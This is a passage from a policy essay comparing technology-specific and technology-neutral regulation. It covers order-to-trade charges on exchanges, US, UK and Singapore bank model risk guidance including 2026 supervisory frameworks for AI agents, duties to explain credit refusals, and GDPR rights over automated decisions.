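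Friederich and Payne's finding on depth is therefore the better evidence about the first few months. It is still unclear whether the loss lasted for years.

### Oslo's exemptions

Oslo's charge took effect on 1 September 2012. The exchange wanted fewer useless messages but did not want to drive away market makers, so it did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. For example, if a share rises and a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices, only the change to the selling price can count, because the higher buying price is a better offer to other traders.

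*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) compared stocks whose order-to-trade ratio had gone above 50 early in 2012 with stocks whose ratio had stayed lower. The difference between the two groups in spreads, depth and volatility did not change significantly between May and September. The paper also compared trading in Oslo with trading in the same stocks on rival exchanges, and again found no sign that the charge had done harm.

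The study could easily have missed a moderate loss of depth. In the comparison between stocks that used the most controls, the estimated fall was about NOK 48,000, or 18% of that spring's average depth of about NOK 267,000. This is close to the Italian figure, but the margin of error was so wide that the true change could have been zero. The comparison with rival exchanges suggested greater depth in Oslo, but that result was not statistically significant either.

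Some evidence suggests that traders changed their behaviour. Where a firm's ratio in a stock was above 50 in May, it fell by an average of 36% by September, while the other ratios rose by an average of 54%. But some of this would have happened anyway, because unusually high ratios tend to return to more normal levels. The exchange told the researchers that nobody had yet paid the charge. Traders may have adjusted their software, or the exemptions may have been so generous that few would ever have owed anything. The researchers' ratios include exempt messages, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

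### Canada and India

In 2012 Canada began charging traders for market surveillance based on the number of messages they sent as well as their trades. Malinova, Park and Riordan, whose results Jørgensen and colleagues summarise, found that spreads immediately rose by 9% because high-frequency market makers pulled back, which raised costs for ordinary investors. Traders did not know at first how much they would owe at the end of the month, so part of the effect may have come from this uncertainty rather than the charge itself.

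Evidence from Italy, Oslo and Canada suggests that a charge should exempt market makers' messages, but India's experience complicates this. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, examines two charges on futures and options at the National Stock Exchange of India.

The exchange introduced the first charge in October 2009 because the volume of orders was slowing its systems. Like the Italian charge, it applied to every trader and every order. The researchers compared futures on 39 stocks with 39 similar stocks that had no futures, over three months before and after. The average order-to-trade ratio in the futures fell by about 4, from 26. Spreads narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points, from 0.19%, and depth rose by about 15%. Some of the messages apparently moved to the ordinary share market, where the charge did not apply and ratios rose.

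India's securities regulator ordered the second charge, which began in July 2012, because it was worried about the growth of algorithmic trading. The charge covered only algorithmic orders and exempted market makers and any order within 1% of the last traded price. Using 41 pairs, the researchers found no significant change in the overall order-to-trade ratio and little effect on liquidity. The share of orders placed outside the 1% band fell by 13 percentage points, so traders seem to have avoided the charge by placing orders closer to the last price.

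| Charge | What counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy, 2012** | All orders | Less depth in the first months, no change in spreads |
| **Oslo, 2012** | Mainly orders cancelled or made worse within a second | No significant change in liquidity |
| **Canada, 2012** | Messages as well as trades | Wider spreads |
| **India, 2009** | All orders for futures and options | Lower ratio, narrower spreads, more depth |
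| **India, 2012** | Algorithmic orders more than 1% from the last price, except market makers' | No change in the overall ratio, little effect on liquidity |

A charge on every order seems to have helped in India and done harm in Italy. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of traders were sending the orders. In Italy, the firms with high ratios probably supplied much of the market's depth. In India in 2009, the fall in the ratio came mainly from a mixed group of clients that included informal fund managers, and many of their orders only clogged the system. With fewer of those orders, market makers lost less money to faster traders.

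The Indian evidence is somewhat weaker than the Italian, because it compares futures with ordinary shares. Anything else that affected only futures in late 2009 could look like an effect of the charge. The Indian evidence also can't show that naming algorithms made the second charge ineffective, because the 1% exemption alone could have done that.

In June 2012 the American exchange Direct Edge began to penalise firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month, but it dropped the scheme after three months. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange concluded that the scheme had discouraged firms from making offers at several prices in rarely traded securities. Those offers produce many messages and few trades, but they are especially useful where few others are willing to trade.

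### Why the ratio drifts

Even a well-designed threshold can become less reliable at identifying bad conduct over time. Order-to-trade ratios in American markets have risen more than tenfold since 2000. Khomyn and Putniņš attribute most of the growth to shares trading on more exchanges and computers making it easier to follow news that affects prices, both of which are harmless.

In their model, a market maker revises its buying and selling prices whenever useful news arrives or somebody trades. It makes the same offers on every exchange, so each revision takes two messages per exchange. This gives:

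ratio = 2 × number of exchanges × (1 + pieces of useful news per trade)

With nine pieces of news per trade, the ratio is 40 if a share trades on two exchanges and 200 if it trades on ten. If trades are spread evenly, the ratio on each exchange equals the overall ratio. Without exemptions, the market maker would go from well below Oslo's threshold to far above it without doing anything wrong. The average American stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and ten in 2018. Cheaper computing pushes the ratio up further, because a market maker can afford to react to more kinds of news.

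Khomyn and Putniņš tested the model on a sample of 241 stocks a year, plus exchange-traded funds, from 1998 to 2018. After they allowed for other factors, each additional exchange was associated with an order-to-trade ratio about 8% higher. The model predicts a larger increase, probably because market makers don't use every exchange. This correlation doesn't prove that extra exchanges caused the increase. The evidence on news is stronger. When the New York Stock Exchange began to show traders its full list of orders in 2002, ratios rose most, relative to Nasdaq stocks, in the stocks that traded mainly on the New York exchange.

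Ratios also differ between securities for reasons unrelated to deception. Exchange-traded funds averaged 349 messages per trade and ordinary stocks 17, because a fund's value follows other prices that market makers can watch continuously. A fixed threshold of 70 would catch the average fund but not the average stock. It would also fall more heavily on small exchanges, where market makers update their offers as often as elsewhere but trade less.

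Khomyn and Putniņš suggest comparing each order-to-trade ratio with the ratio that ordinary market making would produce in the same stock on the same day. In November 2018, 17% of the daily ratios they checked exceeded that benchmark. Regulators could use the excess to decide where to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation. A spoofer could also stay under the benchmark in a security whose normal ratio is high.

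This drift is easy to miss if one judges a rule by how long it lasts, because a charge can stay in force unchanged for years while it covers more and more harmless trading. The coverage of the AI Act's computing threshold can drift in the same way.

### How far the evidence applies to AI rules

The studies show that firms respond quickly to a charge based on a proxy, even when little money is at stake. They provide much less evidence on whether the response reduces the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Consob wanted to make manipulation harder, but both Italian studies measured trading conditions, not cases of manipulation. The charge might have reduced depth while preventing some spoofing, or reduced depth without preventing any.

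The results are most relevant to AI rules that use a technical quantity, such as computing power, to identify dangerous systems. They don't carry over to AI-specific rules in general. A charge puts a price on one type of message, and firms can avoid it by sending fewer, but many AI rules require testing or documentation, which firms can't avoid that way. A rule that depends on a system's use, such as grading exams, also has no numerical proxy that can drift in this way.

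Even for trading, the studies don't show whether technology-specific or technology-neutral rules work better, because they compare a charge with no charge. The neutral alternative is a ban on manipulation that applies to anyone who places deceptive orders, by hand or by algorithm. A fair test would compare a market that charges for messages with one where the same effort goes into enforcing such a ban.

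## Model risk guidance for banks

Exchanges use proxies such as the order-to-trade ratio because they see a trader's messages but not the program that sends them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can visit a bank, ask how its software works and read the test results. American supervisors have used this access to promote model risk management, in which a bank tests, independently challenges and monitors the quantitative models it relies on.

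US bank regulators' guidance on models began with one technology. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners guidance on credit-scoring models, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In 2000 it published more general guidance that focused on checking models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued joint guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, on every stage of a model's life. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to all the banking organisations the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their size and complexity.

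### What counted as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The data can include expert opinion, as long as the result is a quantity. Whether a method counts as a model depends mainly on what it produces, so a spreadsheet and a neural network can both qualify.

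A model can cause losses if it contains errors, or if it is sound but somebody uses it for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model of car loans to mortgages. Misuse is easy to overlook because a test of the original model won't reveal it.

### One credit model from design to monitoring

Suppose a bank is building a model to predict which car loan applicants will default. Under the 2011 guidance, its developers first write down what the model is for. They then explain the method, show that the past loans in their data resemble the loans the bank plans to make, and test extreme cases, such as an applicant with very high debts.

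People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval then validate it. They check whether the choice of variables makes sense, and change an applicant's income slightly to see whether the prediction jumps. They might notice that all the past loans date from years of low unemployment. The bank could find more data or restrict the model to small loans. If serious faults remain, the bank should reject the model or use it only under tight constraints.

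The guidance calls this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The reviewers need a reason to look for faults, enough expertise to find them and enough authority to get them fixed. Loan officers can't meet all three conditions themselves, because they are unlikely to question a mistake that works in their favour.

After the model goes into use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. Suppose the model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default. If each default were independent, chance alone would give a result between about 267 and 333 in 95% of cases. If 420 default, the bank needs to find out why. The model may be missing a variable, or there may be a recession. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so the normal range is wider than 267 to 333. The comparison also leaves out the applicants the bank refused, some of whom would have repaid.

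Banks should also track how often employees overrule a model. If loan officers often overrule it and their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revising. At least once a year, banks should review whether each model still works and whether the existing checks are sufficient.

### Where machine learning fitted and where it didn't

When a bank replaced a simple scoring formula with a neural network, it was still turning data into an estimate of default risk, so the 2011 guidance applied without amendment. This is one of the better examples of a technology-neutral definition covering a new technique.

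Applying the checks to neural networks was harder. Banks were supposed to document a model's "design, theory, and logic" and generally support them with published research. A neural network may predict defaults well even if no one can explain why those borrowers default. Validators can still test its predictions and how they respond to small changes in the inputs, but they can't fully check how it reaches them. This can also make it harder for a lender to meet its separate legal duty to explain credit refusals.

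Models bought from other companies caused a similar problem. The guidance applied the same validation to them as to a bank's own models, and banks had to ask sellers for evidence of how they had developed and tested their products. Sellers often treat their code and data as trade secrets, and a small bank probably has little power to insist on disclosure.

Banks also complained about repeated validation, but part of that burden came from how people read the guidance. The yearly review could just confirm earlier work, and the guidance let banks decide how often to do a full validation. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. The requirement to validate material changes is harder to avoid. If a supplier changes a model substantially every month, the bank may need 12 validations a year.

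Generative AI made it unclear which systems meet the definition of a model. A language model that writes a letter to a customer calculates probabilities internally, but its output is text, so on a literal reading it produces no "quantitative estimate". If the bank asks the same language model to rate an applicant's risk from 1 to 100, the language model fits the definition.

It is hard to establish how much harm the guidance prevented. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* presents SR 11-7 as the response to models that badly underestimated losses before the 2008 financial crisis, and credits it with protecting economic stability. But supervisors introduced it alongside many other post-crisis reforms, including higher capital requirements, and applied it so widely that no obvious group of similar banks was left for comparison.

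### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Fed calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a formula in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011, supervisors warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". The change spares banks from documenting trivial calculations, a burden that Wall Street complained the SEC's predictive-analytics proposal would impose. But the agencies did not say how complex a method has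 to be, so banks can still dispute which methods are covered under the new test.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. The FDIC's previous threshold, set in 2017, was $1 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the new figure comes from the OCC, which treats banks below $30 billion as community banks.

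Banks also have more freedom. There is no yearly review, and a bank can decide that a model is immaterial and do little more than list it and watch for changes. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank adds suitable controls. When validators cannot fully inspect a model, they may rely on measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models, which is a sensible way to handle opaque neural networks.

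The agencies state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices".

The guidance thus became more open-ended in content but more technology-specific in scope. The most important exclusion is of generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies left out as "novel and rapidly evolving". Supporters of technology-neutral principles usually treat rapid change as a reason for open wording instead. The exclusion is also awkward in practice, because the guidance covers a bank that scores loan applicants with an ordinary neural network but not one that gets the same scores from a generative model.

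The OCC withdrew its 1997 credit-scoring guidance on the same day. That guidance covered only one type of model but lasted 29 years, almost twice as long as SR 11-7. This is weak evidence for technology-specific guidance, because although credit scoring remained common, the 1997 document may also have survived because nobody took the time to withdraw it after the broader guidance appeared. The OCC did not identify any problems with it in its bulletin.

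### What banks still have to do about generative AI

Under the footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI, a bank should use its own general "risk management and governance practices" to decide what governance and controls are appropriate for "any tools, processes, or systems not covered".

Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers read this to mean that generative AI remains subject to the same general expectations as the rest of a bank's business. Stanley (2026) takes a similar view in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation.

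The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their use, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who challenges the results, but the bank has no agreed standard for a good answer. The piece also points out that when several agents work on one task, each can pass its mistakes to the next. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years but only 21% had a mature way to govern them. Those figures cover companies in general, so banks may be better prepared.

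The critics are right about the missing standard, but SR 11-7 was better suited to groups of AI agents than the opinion piece suggests. In that 2011 guidance, the agencies told banks to consider how models depend on each other and to test how one model's results affect others that use them. The agencies could have kept those principles for AI agents and dropped the parts that didn't fit.

The two readings also disagree more about how supervisors will apply the law than about the law itself. A general duty to run a bank safely can cover any technology, but it gives a bank little warning of what examiners will object to, and it depends on their willingness to object. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate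 criticism. If examiners are limited in this way, the general duty that remains for generative AI is weaker in practice than its wording suggests.

Officials did not agree on the next step. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Some attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thought examiners already had usable tools (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

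In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is not clear that they have. In September, the headline of PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still referred to a federal gap.

State supervisors moved first. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at banks and other state-licensed financial companies, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The framework contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC supervises most of the largest banks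 because they have national charters.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published its own framework for examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its 16 components include permitted uses, human oversight, data, privacy, cybersecurity, suppliers and testing. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance still applies to other AI models.

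The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot gives a customer illegal advice, the bank has a compliance problem, and if an agent sends a payment twice, it has an operational one. AI can make either problem more likely or more serious, but the bank should manage both along with its other compliance and operational risks. This is how a technology-neutral rule works, although the OCC document applies only when a bank uses AI.

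The framework illustrates how a bank might sort uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the possible consequences of a failure, the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system decide or do) and the degree of human oversight. It need not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

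A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the simple agent makes a million transfers a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of $1,000. Its 100 mistakes cost $100,000. The drafting model produces 2,000 memos a year and makes a serious mistake in one out of 20, an error rate 500 times higher. But employees catch 95 of its 100 mistakes, and the other five cost $2,000 each, for a total of $10,000. If employees stopped reading the drafts carefully and caught none of the mistakes, the cost would rise to $200,000, twice that of the agent. The lower tier therefore makes sense only if human reviewers actually catch mistakes.

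The example also exposes a weakness in the April guidance, which excludes both simple rule-based software and agentic AI.

| System | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural network that scores loan applicants** | Covered | Covered | Mainly left to the April guidance |
| **Simple rules-based agent that starts transactions** | Probably not covered, because it produces no estimate | Not covered | Covered, possibly high risk |
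| **Language model that drafts internal memos** | Doubtful, because it produces text | Not covered | Covered, probably lower risk |

The framework fills part of the gap the agencies left in April. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what examiners may look for. For instance, before using an agent, a bank may record which data it can see, what it can do and when a person must step in. The bank may distinguish between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the system and can intervene. It may also treat an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit. The framework also brings back some principles of model risk management, adapted to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question.

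None of this binds banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because a sensible compliance officer prepares for an examiner's likely questions. SR 11-7 gained much of its influence in the same way. It was also formally non-binding, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations. The opinion piece in American Banker adds that the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

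This arrangement lets the OCC revise the framework quickly, and it plans to do so regularly. But banks can't safely ignore the framework, and they can't rely on it as a defence if an examiner wants something else.

### When the label changes

The OCC's framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, after an executive order published in October 2026. A footnote defines the term to include the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

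Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the OCC's use of the term can include a simple agent that follows a few rules. The technology didn't change when the label did, and the footnote avoids a sudden change in coverage by referring to the old statutory definition. However, the words "promise" and "potential" don't help determine whether a particular program is covered. State examiners still use the term AI, so they and the OCC can now use different names for the same chatbot.

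The renaming causes few problems here because the risk tiers depend on what a system can do and who oversees it. A binding rule that applied only to "artificial intelligence", without defining it, could have caused disputes about whether it covered SI. Technology labels can therefore go out of date for political as well as technical reasons, so drafters who need a label would do better to tie it to a stable definition.

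### Britain and Singapore

British supervisors kept a broad definition of a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They resemble SR 11-7, with principles on identifying models, governance, development, independent validation and reducing risk. But the PRA's definition includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that produces text. The PRA also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if they aren't models. The American agencies excluded both kinds of system in April 2026.

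The PRA's principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. For those banks, the PRA chose to cover AI in its general principles rather than write separate ones.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, made a similar choice. In 2025 it said it did not plan to add rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers and the personal accountability of senior managers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish, by the end of the year, practical guidance on how the existing rules apply to AI. The committee mainly complained that firms didn't know what the general duties required, which more guidance could fix without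 changing the scope of those duties.

Singapore chose AI-specific guidance. In November 2025 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including their use of generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would list its uses of AI and rate them by impact, complexity and how heavily it relies on them. Impact and reliance are close to the OCC's tests of consequences and transfer of agency, so complexity is the main difference. Counting complexity would raise the rating of the sophisticated drafting model, perhaps unnecessarily, but would also draw attention to systems that are harder to test.

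The best survey evidence on how well financial firms understand their AI comes from answers by 118 firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in 2024. Of these firms, 75% already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous, so the survey describes a period before AI agents became common. Only 34% of the firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding, largely because they had bought models from other companies. These were self-assessments, and some firms may have overstated their understanding. A firm that doesn't understand a model it has bought will struggle to validate it under the PRA's principles or rate its complexity under Singapore's guidelines.

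## Explanations and rights owed to people when machines decide

A lender that doesn't understand its own model may be unable to tell applicants why it refused them. American law makes lenders give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a computer decided. European data-protection law gives people extra rights when a computer decided alone. Both laws help people learn why a company turned them down and challenge mistakes.

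### The American duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to explain refusals. This requirement makes discrimination harder to hide and lets rejected applicants learn what to improve.

The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve originally wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or explains how to ask for them. Cutting an existing customer's credit limit can also count as adverse action.

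The duty is technology-neutral. In its official interpretation, the CFPB (2014) applies the Act and the regulation to "all methods of credit evaluation", including personal judgement and credit scoring. The reasons given must be specific and must be the main ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

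### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts and adds them up. In an invented example, a lender requires 175 points and an applicant gets 130.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who narrowly passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment history** | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| **Debt compared with income** | 35 | 55 | 65 |
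| **Length of credit history** | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| **Time in current job** | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| **Total** | 130 | 180 | 188 |

The official interpretation approves two ways for a lender to choose which reasons to give. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed, which in this example are payment history (30 points below) and debt (20 points below). Or it can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which puts debt first (30 points below) and payment history second (20 points below). If the lender gave only one reason, the method would determine which one the applicant saw.

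The lender must give the real reason even when it sounds odd. The interpretation's example is the age of an applicant's car. If the scorecard deducted points for an old car, the notice has to mention the car's age, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

### Finding the reasons in a machine-learning model

In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, so no fact is worth a fixed number of points. Suppose a model puts a typical approved applicant's risk of default at 4%. Late payments alone would raise the risk to 6%, and a short time in the current job alone would raise it to 5%. Both together would raise it to 18%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%.

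Late payments alone add 2 percentage points and the short time in the job alone adds 1, but together they add 14, so the lender needs some way to divide the extra 11 points between them. One common method, Shapley values, averages the effect of each fact over every order in which the facts could be added. Late payments add 2 points if they come first and 13 if second, an average of 7.5. The short time in the job adds 1 point if it comes first and 12 if second, an average of 6.5.

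The lender could now list late payments and time in the job as its main reasons. Both are accurate, but the applicant would not learn from the notice that removing either problem would cut the risk to 5% or 6%, which is low enough for approval. Regulation B requires the lender to give its reasons for the refusal, but not to explain what would have changed the decision.

A real model may use hundreds of facts, many of them closely related, so the four largest contributions may explain only a small part of the result. Which contributions rank largest also depends on the "typical" applicant the lender uses for comparison. In January 2025 the CFPB reported in its *Supervisory Highlights* that some credit card lenders used models with more than 1,000 inputs and had not adequately tested their methods for choosing reasons. A technology-neutral duty can therefore apply to a new technique from the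 first day, but lenders and examiners still have a hard technical problem to solve.

### The scoring definition in Regulation B

Regulation B has also contained a technology-specific definition since the 1970s. Congress had banned age discrimination, but age helps predict whether people repay, so the drafters had to decide when lenders could use it. They let lenders use age more freely in statistical systems than in loan officers' judgments.

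The text reproduced by Lexaris defines a credit scoring system as one that "evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness mechanically". To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must meet four conditions. Its developers must base it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build it to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, and develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it from time to time and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

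The Federal Reserve (2010) explained that a qualifying system may use age as a predictive factor, but not race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The system must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably on age as the most favoured younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to a 25-year-old and 30 to a 45-year-old, it must give a 70-year-old at least 30. A loan officer who relies on judgement can consider age only to assess something relevant to repayment, such as whether retirement will soon reduce an applicant's income.

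According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the definition matters only if a system considers age. A system that doesn't meet it is still legal, but Regulation B treats that system as judgemental and gives it less freedom to use age. Misreading the definition therefore does limited harm, because the technology-neutral rules on discrimination and giving reasons apply either way.

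That probably helps explain why the definition has lasted nearly 50 years. The definition also doesn't specify a statistical technique. Its drafters had simple scorecards in mind, but a neural network can qualify if its developers use suitable data and its predictions prove accurate. A definition limited to the scorecards of 1977 would have left lenders arguing over whether each new method qualified.

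### Federal guidance on AI and refusals

As lenders adopted machine learning, the CFPB (2022) announced that their existing duty to give specific reasons for refusals still applied, even if they relied on complex algorithms. The accompanying guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated to explain. On this reading, a lender that can't identify the reasons can't lawfully use the model to refuse credit, so a technology-neutral rule can in effect exclude a technology.

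In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not choose from the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when none of those reasons was accurate. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, which its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that guidance that goes beyond the law is invalid, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if that guidance is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

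The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but it removed the clearest official account of how that duty applies to AI. A lender could now argue that a vague reason from the sample form is enough, though the regulation's wording gives that argument little support. This is a smaller loss than the one at the FDA, which said in guidance that it would not enforce parts of its rule on electronic records.

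### A European right that depends on automation

The European approach began in France. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number, and the public outcry led to a data-protection law in January 1978. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People could also learn and challenge the reasoning of an automated system used against them.

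The EU adopted a weaker version in Article 15 of its 1995 data-protection directive. Member states had to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal qualities, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Companies could still automate a decision about a contract if they granted the person's request or provided safeguards, such as a chance to respond. The European Commission had worried that decision-makers would give computer results too much weight because the results looked objective.

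Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive in May 2018. It covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, including those that don't involve the evaluation of personal characteristics that Article 15 required. It allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

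Most of the GDPR applies to personal data regardless of the technology used, but Article 22 is technology-specific because it applies only to automated decisions. It is still broad, since it covers decisions made by a table of simple rules as well as those made by a neural network.

### One loan refusal under Article 22

Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a €10,000 loan. The bank buys her credit score from an agency, and its software rejects her because the score is below 600. She has rights under Article 22 of the GDPR only if the refusal meets three conditions.

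First, there must be a decision. The bank's refusal is one, and the agency's score may be one too, as the EU's highest court later held. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. It does here, because the software applied the limit and sent the refusal without anyone looking at it. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so this test is usually easy to meet for loans.

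The bank then has to show that an exception applies. It might argue that it needs an automated check to decide whether to enter the contract. If that argument succeeds, the refusal is lawful, but the woman can ask a person to reconsider it. That person might find that the agency confused her with someone else. Article 22 gives her no right to the loan, and a careful reviewer may refuse her again.

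The table shows how small changes in the bank's procedure can change her rights. The American column covers the same case with an applicant in the United States.

| How the bank refuses | US right to reasons? | Does Article 22 cover the bank's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| **Software sends the refusal** | Yes | Yes |
| **An employee approves every refusal without checking it** | Yes | Yes, if the applicant can show or the court finds that the review was nominal |
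| **An employee considers the score and other evidence, and can overrule the software** | Yes | No |
| **A loan officer relies on personal judgement** | Yes | No |

### The problem of nominal human review

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, even one who changes nothing. In guidelines completed in 2018, European data-protection regulators warned that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all relevant data.

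This principle is hard to apply. In one Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the cases. On appeal in 2023, a higher court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber had not heard the drivers' side and had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

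Uber has the evidence about what its reviewers did, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. The appeal court put that burden on the company. Otherwise, a driver would have had to prove that unknown employees in another office had not properly considered the case.

Review statistics alone may not show whether an employee is really checking a machine's decisions. An employee who reviews 1,000 of the software's refusals in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each. If the employee overturns only five, the software may be very accurate, or the employee may be approving refusals without checking them. A better test would be to add some refusals with known mistakes and count how many the employee catches.

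Even sincere reviewers may perform badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and the research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect and that a formal reviewer can make a bad system look legitimate. The policies covered governments, not lenders, but reviewers at lenders are likely to have similar difficulty noticing a computer's mistakes.

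### SCHUFA and the agency behind the score

Article 22 had another gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. A bank employee could make the final decision but almost always follow a credit agency's score. The bank could then say that a person had decided, and the agency could say that it had only supplied information. The bank often couldn't explain the score because the agency kept its method secret.

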